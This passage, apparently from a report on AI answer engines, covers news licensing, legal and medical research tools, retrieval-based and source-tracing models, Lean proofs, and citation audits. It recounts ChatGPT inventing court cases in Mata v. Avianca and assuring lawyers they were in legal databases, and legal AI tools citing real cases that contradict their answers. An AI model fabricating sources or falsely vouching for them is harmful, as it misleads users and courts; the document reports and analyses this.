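Many publishers have chosen to sell licenses. Tobitt's 2026 list includes a deal worth up to $50 million a year for Meta to use News Corp's content in its AI products. OpenAI's deal with the publisher of the Times of India could reportedly be worth about $5 million a year. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement, which the lawsuit probably helped to bring about.

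Copyright law gives American publishers a bargaining advantage that Mark Walters did not have in his defamation case against OpenAI. If they registered their articles in time, they can claim statutory damages without proving their losses. A court usually awards between $750 and $30,000 per work, but can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. At the maximum, damages for 334 articles would cost an AI company slightly more than one year of Meta's deal with News Corp. At the minimum, they would cost about $250,000. If the use was fair, the company would owe nothing. But a large newspaper may have hundreds of thousands of articles, so a license can seem less expensive than going to court even when the company has only a modest chance of losing.

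Licenses can include terms on attribution. OpenAI's agreement with the German publisher Axel Springer, announced in December 2023, lets ChatGPT summarize the publisher's articles, including some behind paywalls, and provides for attribution and links to the full text. Copyright law may have indirectly encouraged citation in this case, because it gave the publisher something to sell and the links were part of the deal. A license can also allow longer quotations, but this one was mainly for summaries.

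Complaints from publishers can have a similar effect before any court rules. In June 2024 Forbes accused Perplexity of using its reporting in a new feature without proper credit. Srinivas conceded that the feature had rough edges and promised to make sources more prominent. The following month Perplexity announced a program to share advertising revenue with publishers. Public criticism and the threat of a lawsuit came at the same time, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

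More visible links may weaken the argument that the answers replace publishers' articles, but only if users click through to the articles. Shorter extracts reduce the copyright risk more directly, but a quotation long enough to show the context often helps a user check an answer more than a link to a paywalled page does. GopherCite attaches a copied passage to each answer. Licensing such passages from every newspaper would be expensive, though a license from a single paper would be easy to get.

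European governments may try to make the bargaining fairer. In a second opinion, on November 19, 2026, Szpunar considered a Belgian law that sets up negotiations between publishers and online services. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports that he would let an authority supervise the negotiations and require the services to provide the necessary information. But publishers would have to remain free to grant permission free of charge, which Spain's 2014 law on news excerpts did not allow. Neither side would have to sign a contract.

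The competition scholar Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the Gemini opinion assumes publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. The earlier German dispute over news previews supports this objection, since Axel Springer held out against Google for only two weeks. A small website like the one that reported on the dolphins has even less bargaining power. Under Szpunar's test, Google wouldn't need a license to repeat facts from that site's articles in a chatbot answer, so long as it obtained them lawfully and didn't retell them too closely.

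## Research tools for lawyers and doctors

A link helps only readers who open it and can judge the source. Lawyers and doctors are trained to do this, and they are professionally responsible for how they use what they find. A court can fine a lawyer for citing a case that doesn't exist, even if a program supplied it. American law exempts some medical software from regulation if a doctor can review the reasons for its advice. Neither rule depends on who wrote the words, so these fields show what companies build when the law favors something other than quotation.

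### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers answered with a document that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Avianca's lawyers reported two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they found "do not stand for the propositions for which they are cited."

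Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, describes how little Mata's lawyers checked. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the filing, looked up one of the decisions it cited and couldn't find it, but relied on it anyway because he didn't believe ChatGPT could invent a case. Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing, read it for style and didn't look at any of the decisions. When the judge demanded copies, the lawyers submitted more invented text. By then, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, ChatGPT had told them the cases were in databases such as LexisNexis and Westlaw.

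In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), as published by Justia, the judge jointly fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also required them to send letters to the judges to whom ChatGPT had attributed the fake opinions. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He imposed the fine for bad faith, because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the mistake early.

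OpenAI was not a party and paid nothing. But a rule that punishes the user can influence the product, because lawyers who fear a fine will pay for software that links to real cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) collects the promises companies made to lawyers. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023, four months after the ruling, and advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations." Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, released a similar tool in November. When it announced another in early 2024, it mentioned the "horror stories" about AI making things up.

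Both companies had probably started work before the ruling, and both already owned enormous databases of cases. Sanctions therefore explain the companies' advertising better than they explain the design of their tools.

### Testing the promise

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool search cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without a database. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and allowed it only after the first results came out.

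The test had 202 questions, which the researchers registered publicly in advance so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers graded every answer by hand. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the original grades, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

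The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave correct information without citing anything. Only a correct answer with valid support counted as accurate. This standard is stricter than checking whether a statement matches its source, because citing a case that a higher court has overruled also counts as an error.

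In the table, the last column is the number of hallucinated answers divided by the number of accurate and hallucinated answers together.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

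GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval helped. But Ask Practical Law AI matched the error rate of Lexis+ AI mostly by giving fewer full answers, and nearly half of the full answers it gave were wrong. The researchers found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools gave an answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, the extra length would raise Lexis's 17% to

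1 − (1 − 0.17)^(350/219) ≈ 26%.

On that rough assumption, length explains a little over half of the gap between the two.

These figures describe products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards, and GPT-4, which Westlaw's tool apparently used, is now several generations old. The researchers also chose hard questions on purpose and did not claim to measure the error rate in everyday work. The kinds of error they found are more useful today than the percentages.

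### Real cases that don't support the answer

Westlaw's tool wrote that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, and it cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The case is real, but the Court held the opposite. In another answer, the tool wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the court was only describing what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge.

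LexisNexis could still say its citations were free of hallucinations, in the narrow sense that they linked to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would pass that test too.

A false citation of this kind is harder to catch than an invented case. A search for an invented case finds nothing, as Schwartz discovered, but a real case comes up with the right name and often the right subject. The lawyer then has to read it, separate the court's decision from the arguments it rejected, and check whether a later court overruled it.

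Quotation would have prevented some of these errors. The sentence in the Second Life case begins "Linden announced that it would recognize," so a lawyer who saw it would know that the company was speaking. But an extractive system could accurately copy a sentence from an overruled case, or from a passage in which a judge sets out the losing side's argument. Lexis+ AI described one overruled California decision as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Avoiding that mistake requires knowledge of how the two cases relate, which neither a quotation nor a link provides.

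Leaving out a bad source can make an error harder to catch. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and the researchers noticed that its AI tool sometimes repeated a rule from such a case without citing the case. They suspected that the software wrote the sentence first, then looked for citations and left out flagged ones. The lawyer therefore received the outdated rule without a link to the flagged case.

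The legal publishers were unusually free to avoid generating text. American court opinions are free of copyright, and the companies own the commentary in their databases, so they could have sold a tool that answered only in long quotations. They chose to generate answers because they thought that was what lawyers would buy. The risk of defamation suits, which might have led them to quote instead, is small because most questions concern legal rules rather than people's reputations.

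Magesh and colleagues warn that companies that sell these tools could also be sued by customers and competitors if they advertise misleading claims of accuracy. A company can reduce that risk by promising less, without changing the product.

### When a doctor can review the reasons

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. The maker of a device may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps professionals make medical decisions. The statute, which govinfo publishes, sets four conditions:

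- The software doesn't analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical study.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations," so that the maker doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

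FDA gives its current reading in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 29, 2026, to replace a three-week-old version. This guidance does not bind companies, as the transcript of Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) explains. Two examples in FDA's guidance show how the fourth condition works.

In the first, software ranks cancer drugs for a patient by analyzing a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full reports, summarizes how strong each study is, and points out which studies best match the patient. It also explains the ranking and shows the warnings from the drugs' labels. The FDA would not regulate this software as a device if it met the other conditions.

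In the second, software ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the studies closest to the patient's case. The FDA would regulate it. A doctor who sees only the ranking can accept or reject it but has no good way to tell whether it suits the patient.

The FDA also thinks software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the software's explanation. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it explains its alerts well. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this point from the third condition to the fourth but still hasn't defined when a decision is urgent.

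FDA regulation applies before anyone is hurt and doesn't determine who pays afterwards. A patient who receives the wrong drug could sue the doctor for malpractice or the software company for careless design, whether or not the FDA regulates the software.

### Showing the reasons or borrowing the words

Because Section 230 depends on who supplied the words and the FDA's fourth condition depends on what the user can see, a product can do well under one and badly under the other.

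If the depression software copied every sentence about each drug from its official label but never explained the ranking, it would fail the FDA's condition even though nearly all of its text was quoted. If it instead wrote its own summary, linked to the studies and explained how they applied to the patient, it could pass. The medical rule gives a company a strong reason to make an answer easier to question, but no reason to prefer quotation. That is much closer to the test of careful design that Henderson and colleagues wanted.

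The rule may also encourage companies to license journal articles. The FDA faulted the depression software partly because doctors couldn't read the full reports, and many medical journals charge for access. A company can summarize the findings without permission, but it may need a license to supply the articles.

A language model fits the rule awkwardly, though, because the FDA wants a doctor to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A model can list studies under a paragraph, but the list doesn't prove that the paragraph was based on them, especially if the software added them afterward. Covington describes the guidance as silent on AI, which seems right apart from a passing reference to machine learning techniques. None of the FDA's examples is a chatbot that answers whatever a doctor types.

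The exclusion also covers only tools for professionals. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients counts as a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce every requirement against such products. The agency can bring excluded software back under regulation, but only after finding that serious harm is reasonably likely and allowing at least 30 days for public comment.

### Tests of OpenEvidence

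OpenEvidence is an answer engine for doctors that draws on medical literature. A third-party profile, *OpenEvidence*, lists partnerships with the American Medical Association and other professional bodies, and a license from the Cochrane Library, which publishes reviews of medical research. The company says that more than 40% of American doctors use it daily. datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* cautions that nobody has published the definition of daily use behind this figure.

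Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts, examined all 4,979 references in its answers, and confirmed none as invented. They did not test whether the cited articles supported the answers, which was where the legal tools had gone wrong. A review of 11 earlier studies, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, also found no invented citations. OpenEvidence did best on questions that clinical guidelines cover, and its accuracy varied in complicated cases.

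Two studies from June 2026 disagree about whether specialized tools give better answers than general models. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a vendor's blog post, compares the two studies. In one, a team at NYU Langone used exam questions, a public set of health questions and 100 real questions from doctors. The team found that three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of a standard medical reference work. On the real questions, the specialized tools did about as well as Google's AI Overviews, according to UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*.

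OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had a conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and the company had refused. JMIR, a medical publisher, reports the accusation and quotes two outside experts who found the results on real questions the most convincing part of the study.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, 2026) reports the second study. According to iatroX, 149 doctors graded answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties and put OpenEvidence ahead on accuracy, source quality and ease of verification. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, who may tend to ask questions it handles well. The two studies also used different model versions and different graders, so neither establishes which product is better. But they make it hard to argue that medical sources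 and links guarantee a more accurate answer.

Outsiders have trouble testing these products. UBC Wiki quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who couldn't use OpenEvidence because she lacked the identification number that American clinicians have, so she couldn't assess its sources or help doctors find the full articles. LexisNexis prohibits automated testing in its terms of service. The FDA's condition wouldn't help outsiders, because it requires a company to show its reasons only to the professional using the software.

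### Whether professionals check

Lotan and colleagues' figures work out to about 33 references per answer. A doctor who spent two minutes on each would need more than an hour to look at them all. A sensible doctor would open only the two or three that matter most, but would first need to know which ones they are. The FDA recommends putting the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader.

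Magesh and colleagues observe that checking every statement and citation by hand takes lawyers much of the time the software was supposed to save. If they skip the checking, they neglect their professional duties. A tool that is right most of the time may make skipping more likely, since people get used to trusting it. The FDA calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and expects it to be stronger when a decision is urgent.

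The medical exclusion requires the maker to intend to make review possible, but it doesn't require anyone to check. A company can therefore meet the condition even if few doctors ever open a link. Companies' own systems can record how often doctors open the links, and a regulator could ask for those records to find out whether the condition works.

*Mata* shows that the threat of punishment doesn't make every lawyer careful. Schwartz had practiced for about 30 years, and LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the document was true. But Avianca's lawyers had a strong incentive to look up the cases, and they exposed the fakes within two weeks. Medicine has no opposing side to check a doctor's references, so a citation to a real article that doesn't support the treatment is much less likely to be noticed.

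## Language models built to quote or to keep their sources removable

A list of references under a medical answer doesn't show which sources, if any, shaped what the model wrote. Some researchers have tried to solve this by changing the model itself, either training it to repeat known texts or keeping those texts in a separate store where people can inspect and delete them. Their experiments also measure how much ability a model loses when it has to stay close to its sources, which lawsuits can't measure.

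### Looking up the next word

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced the nearest-neighbor language model. They ran an ordinary model once over a large collection of text. For every word, they saved the word and the list of numbers the model uses to represent the passage before it. Passages that call for the same next word tend to get similar numbers, so "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should end up close together.

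When the model writes, the software finds the stored passages closest to the text so far and looks at the word that followed each one. It then mixes those words with the model's own prediction:

P(word) = λ × P_store(word) + (1 − λ) × P_model(word)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the store counts. A stored passage at distance d has weight e^(−d), so closer passages count more. P_store(word) is that word's share of the total weight.

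Suppose the text so far is "The jury found the company liable for", and the model alone gives "fraud" a probability of 0.30 and "stealing" 0.20. The software finds three passages, with invented distances:

| Stored passage | Next word | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A jury found the company liable for | stealing | 1 | 0.368 |
| A judge held the bank responsible for | fraud | 2 | 0.135 |
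| Prosecutors charged two engineers with | stealing | 3 | 0.050 |

"Stealing" has about 76% of the weight and "fraud" has 24%. With λ at 0.25, the final probability of "stealing" is 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.34, and that of "fraud" is 0.29. The store has changed the most likely word from "fraud" to "stealing", and anyone can look up the passages that caused the change.

The result still isn't a quotation, because the next word may come from other passages or mostly from the model, and the finished sentence may appear nowhere in the store. Volokh's argument about a defamatory post assembled from words on different web pages would apply here too, so a company probably couldn't get Section 230 immunity just by naming a source for each word.

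Researchers usually judge such models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is about as hard as picking among ten equally likely words. On Wikipedia articles, the store cut perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, although it contained only the model's own training text. It helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

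In another test, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and let it look up text in a store of 3 billion. It reached a perplexity of 13.73 (lower is better), compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion tokens. If looking text up can replace training on it, a company could train its model without any text it might later have to delete, and keep that text in the store.

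### A store for risky text

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model on text with little legal risk and put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, in a store that the model uses only when generating text. They cite the lawsuits over AI training as a reason for the project, and they thank Henderson and Lemley for discussing the law with them. The law's influence on the design is therefore much clearer than for search snippets or answer engines, but it came from copyright and privacy law, not from Section 230.

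Their training collection, the Open License Corpus, has 228 billion tokens. It contains public domain text such as court opinions and old books, material under permissive software licenses, and works such as Wikipedia whose licenses require credit. It isn't clear how a model could give that credit, so the main experiments left those works out and used the remaining 99.6 billion tokens. About 59% of this was code, 27% was legal text, and 0.2% was news.

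The researchers compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size that others had trained with similar computing power, mostly on high-risk text. The table gives perplexities for some of the eight kinds of text they tested.

| Test text | SILO without the store | SILO with the store | Pythia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
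| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the store closed about 91% of the gap between SILO and Pythia (7.0 of 7.7 points). But it closed only 28% of the gap for books, which are among the texts most likely to get a company sued. The comparison also favors SILO, because SILO had a store matched to each test (news for the news test, for instance) and Pythia had none. Pythia improved too when it was given a store.

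*SILO Language Models* tested deletion by measuring how well the SILO model predicted each Harry Potter novel when the other six were in the store of text it consults. Its average perplexity (lower is better) was 12.9. Removing the six novels required no retraining and raised the perplexity to 16.5, close to the 17.4 the model reached with no store. The store also lets the software credit a source. In a scene from the sixth novel, SILO predicted the name of the prison, "Azkaban", with the help of a passage from the fourth.

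Searching a store of 410 million tokens slowed the model from about 1,830 tokens a second to 32 on the researchers' machine. The machine had slow disks, so better hardware would probably narrow the difference.

SILO also leaves much of the legal risk in place. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a company may still need permission to put copyrighted text in the store, and that the model can still copy from it. They argue only that crediting sources and being able to delete them would strengthen a fair use defense. American rulings have since made the design less attractive. Judges were fairly lenient about training data in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, so an American company that adopted SILO's design might be moving newspaper articles out of the training data and into a store that publishers would challenge, as they have challenged Cohere and Perplexity. The design makes more sense in Germany, where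 the Munich court treated the lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized as copies inside the models.

### When a similar passage misleads

A model can get better at predicting text without getting better at answering questions. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added stores of text to three models and tested them on 22 sets of tasks. The stores generally helped with simple tasks, such as telling whether a review was positive, but usually made results slightly worse on tasks that required reasoning. With a store of general text, Llama 2's score fell from 14.8% to 12.1% on grade-school math problems and from 41.8% to 38.3% on difficult science questions.

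Two of the wrong answers show how this happens. One question was which supermarket chain is the largest in the UK. The model alone correctly answered Tesco, but with the store it answered Asda, because a stored article contained the words "Supermarket giant Asda". Another question was how many musical instruments someone owns if they have three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The model alone correctly answered 11. With the store it answered 10, and one of the passages it had retrieved was about the length of passwords. The right number depended on the question, so there was no reason to expect it in a passage about something else.

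Better search would solve only part of the problem. For a set of questions that require combining two facts, Geng and colleagues made sure that the retrieved words always included the right answer. The score rose from about 25 to 50 out of 100.

The losses were small, and one of the three models hardly changed. The models had seven or eight billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, and the largest store held only 610 million tokens. The stores also directly changed the probability of each word. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model instead reads whole passages and can work out how they relate to the question, so this experiment is not much evidence against answer engines.

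### Training a model to quote from memory

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used no store. They had a model write several answers to each question and calculated what share of each answer's 25-character sequences appeared in Wikipedia. For each question, they picked two answers of similar length and trained the model to prefer the one with more matches. They found the matches with a Bloom filter, the data structure MemFree uses to block copied text.

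The training raised the share of matching text in Llama 2's answers from 34.9% to 54.5%. When the model continued the opening of a Wikipedia article, the share rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. The training also fixed some mistakes. Llama 2 had written that LeBron James had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball, but after the training it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, in words largely taken from Wikipedia.

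The model's scores fell by less than two points on each of four general tests. On a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The share that were informative, whether or not they were true, fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, which suggests that the model avoided answering slightly more often.

But 25 characters is only about five words, and many short fragments score the same as one long quotation. If both pages about Dana Whitlock were in the collection, a sentence joining "Whitlock advised the company" to "liable for stealing trade secrets" would score well. The reader also gets no quotation marks or link unless another program finds the match and adds them. This method doesn't guarantee a full quotation from a named source, which would be much easier to check. Zhang and colleagues also warn developers to use only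 trusted public sources such as Wikipedia, partly because of copyright.

### Tracing an answer after the model has written it

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), works without changing the model or reducing its abilities. It searches for exact matches between a finished answer and everything Ai2 used to train its OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) explain in *OLMoTrace* that the index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so the software can find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool highlights the longest and most unusual matches and displays the documents they came from.

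Of the designs discussed so far, OLMoTrace came closest to an ordinary product. In 2025, Ai2 made it available in its Playground, a public website for chatting with Ai2's models. The nearest-neighbor model, the quoting method and SILO are research projects, and their papers don't describe any commercial use.

Any company could build a tool like OLMoTrace for its own models, since it has the training data. But the tool would show users, and lawyers for potential plaintiffs, which copyrighted texts the company had used. Liu and colleagues mention that OLMoTrace could expose copyrighted and personal material. Ai2 already publishes its training data, so it risks less by offering the tool.

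Liu and colleagues also warn users not to treat the matched documents as citations or as the cause of the answer, because the model may have learned the same words elsewhere. An AI model they used to rate the results judged the top document relevant to the conversation 63% of the time. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a program broke its long matches into short ones that many files share, so OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first.

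*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to examine an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% was in its final decision. A decision takes only a few words, so its share was bound to be small. Still, a user who wanted to know why the model made a decision would have learned little from the matches.

### Removable modules and openly licensed text

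Ai2 also helped develop a way to remove data from a trained model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model trained on public text. A newspaper, for example, can copy part of that model, train the copy on its own articles, and share the resulting module without sharing the articles. A router, a small component that chooses modules for each token, combines the newspaper's module with those from other owners. If the newspaper's contract ends, the developer can remove its module without retraining the rest.

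In a test with a public module and three others, the combined model averaged 47.8 points on 24 tasks, against 36.9 for the public model alone. The paper reports an average gain of 41%, but these two averages imply about 30%. A conventional model trained on the mixed data with the same computing power scored 46.3, but got through only half of it. With twice the computing power and all the data, it scored 51.5. At equal computing power, keeping the data separable therefore reduced performance little or not at all, but a developer with more computing power could do better by mixing everything. When the researchers removed a module trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed at anything else.

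FlexOlmo can't delete as precisely as SILO, which can drop a single article. To remove one article from a FlexOlmo module, its owner would have to retrain the module without it. FlexOlmo also doesn't show which article influenced an answer. And sharing a module can reveal some of its training data. When the researchers prompted the model with the openings of 10,000 math documents, it nearly reproduced what came next in 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen those documents.

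Developers can avoid the problem by training only on openly licensed text. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of it and trained two models called Comma. These did about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar computing power. They were strong on code and academic knowledge but weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because few people put open licenses on personal blogs or articles about hobbies. Qwen3, a newer model of about the same size, did better on most tests, but its developers trained it on 18 to 36 times as many tokens, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to licensing.

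Other languages have less openly licensed text. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest openly licensed German collection at the time, with about 155 billion tokens. Old books can add a lot of text, but nothing about recent events. *Common Corpus* (2025) includes about two million public domain volumes from the Internet Archive.

Confirming that a text has an open license is also hard, because people repost other people's work under licenses they had no right to give. Kandpal and colleagues point out that even SILO's supposedly low-risk corpus included discussions from Hacker News, which have no open license. Many open licenses also require credit, but tracing an answer to the training texts that influenced it is still an unsolved research problem. Training on openly licensed text doesn't make a model truthful either, so a Comma model could invent an accusation against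 Whitlock as easily as any other model could.

### Answers that no source contains

A system that can only quote cannot write a program for an unusual spreadsheet or plan a particular hospital's move to a new building. It might find useful examples, but somebody would still have to adapt and combine them. An open mathematical problem is the extreme case, because there is no published proof to quote.

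Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

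A proof in Lean consists of a statement and the steps that lead to it. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one might write the numbers as 2a and 2b, add them to get 2a + 2b, and rewrite this as 2(a + b). Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions and results that Lean has already accepted. It makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the step, or whether anyone has written it before. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this is why researchers can trust proofs generated by AI.

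People still have to check that the statement means what it should. A flawless proof that the sum of two even numbers is a number would be useless. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis they wrote for Lean's shared library. Mathematicians could check that short statement and leave the millions of steps to the computer.

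By January 2026, Lean's website had reported that people and AI systems working together had produced Lean proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Formal checking can take a lot of work, however. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes the de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the ordinary version. The blog's author suspects that this ratio is very large in theoretical computer science and that this is why few of the field's theorems are in Lean. Shorter formal proofs are sometimes possible. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed both the original proof and a version of only 76,000 lines, posted on November 25.

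For proofs and code, checking can replace attribution as evidence that an answer is right, but it doesn't settle who deserves credit. The proof checker Lean would accept a proof copied from a textbook just as it would a new one, and a program that passes every test may still contain someone else's code without the required license.

Most answers are also harder to check than a proof. Ordinary tests of a program cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A hospital can rehearse parts of a move, but it won't know whether the whole plan works until the day of the move. Whether anyone has accused Whitlock of stealing trade secrets depends on what people have said and done, which can't be derived from definitions. To answer that question, a system still needs a newspaper or a court record.

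## Whether citations make answers more accurate and easier to check

Suppose an answer engine writes "Whitlock advised the company for six years" and links to her university profile. The sentence may be false, or the profile may not support it. The model may have learned the sentence in training and found the profile afterward, so the link doesn't show where the sentence came from. Or the profile may be so long that nobody will look for the right line. A product can avoid one of these problems and still have the others. Researchers have mostly measured whether the linked page supports the sentence, because they can do that without finding out whether the sentence is true.

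### The first audit of answer engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 questions to each and paid 34 people to compare the answers with the linked pages. They used two measures. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their links fully support. Citation precision is the share of links that support their sentence. (A link that supports only part of a sentence counts if other links supply the rest.)

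Suppose an answer about Whitlock has four sentences:

- "Whitlock advised the company for six years," with a link to her profile, which supports it.
- "A jury found the company liable for stealing trade secrets," with a link to the newspaper, which supports it.
- "Whitlock faced accusations of helping the company," with a link to the same newspaper article, which contradicts it.
- "She denied them," with no link.

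Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three links support their sentence, so precision is 67%. An answer that accurately repeated a false newspaper report would score 100% on both measures.

On average, the four products had a recall of 51.5% and a precision of 74.5%. YouChat's recall was only 11.1%, because it often gave no links. The raters still gave the answers an average of 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness.

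Bing Chat had the most accurate links, with a precision of 89.5%, but the lowest usefulness rating. Liu and colleagues think it was rated low because it copied so closely from its sources. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which its links supported but which didn't answer the question. YouChat had the least accurate links and the highest usefulness rating. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggested that staying close to a source made answers less useful.

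### From quotation to free writing

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) built systems to measure that loss in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*. They divided the range between a search engine and a chatbot into five steps. Hashimoto is also one of the three scholars who warned in 2023 that liability law could favor quotation.

| Step | What the system may do | Average length in words |
|---|---|---:|
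| Extractive | List copied passages | 236 |
| Quoted | Join short quotations with a few words of its own | 57 |
| Paraphrased | Reword the quotations but keep all their information | 60 |
| Entailed | Leave things out and draw conclusions that follow from the quotations | 33 |
| Abstractive | Add claims that the quotations don't contain | 38 |

One test question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations about the films and their directors, and the reader had to draw the conclusion. The entailed answer began with "No", followed by the explanation that one director was Argentine and the other British. None of the quotations compared the two directors, so a system that could only quote could not give that answer.

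GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers from passages the researchers supplied, then turned each into a paraphrased, an entailed and an abstractive version. The researchers also tested GPT-4 with links that other software added later, and Google's Gemini as it was in August and September 2024. Thirty-one raters judged the answers to 480 questions, including ordinary Google searches, requests for medical advice and requests to explain something to a third grader.

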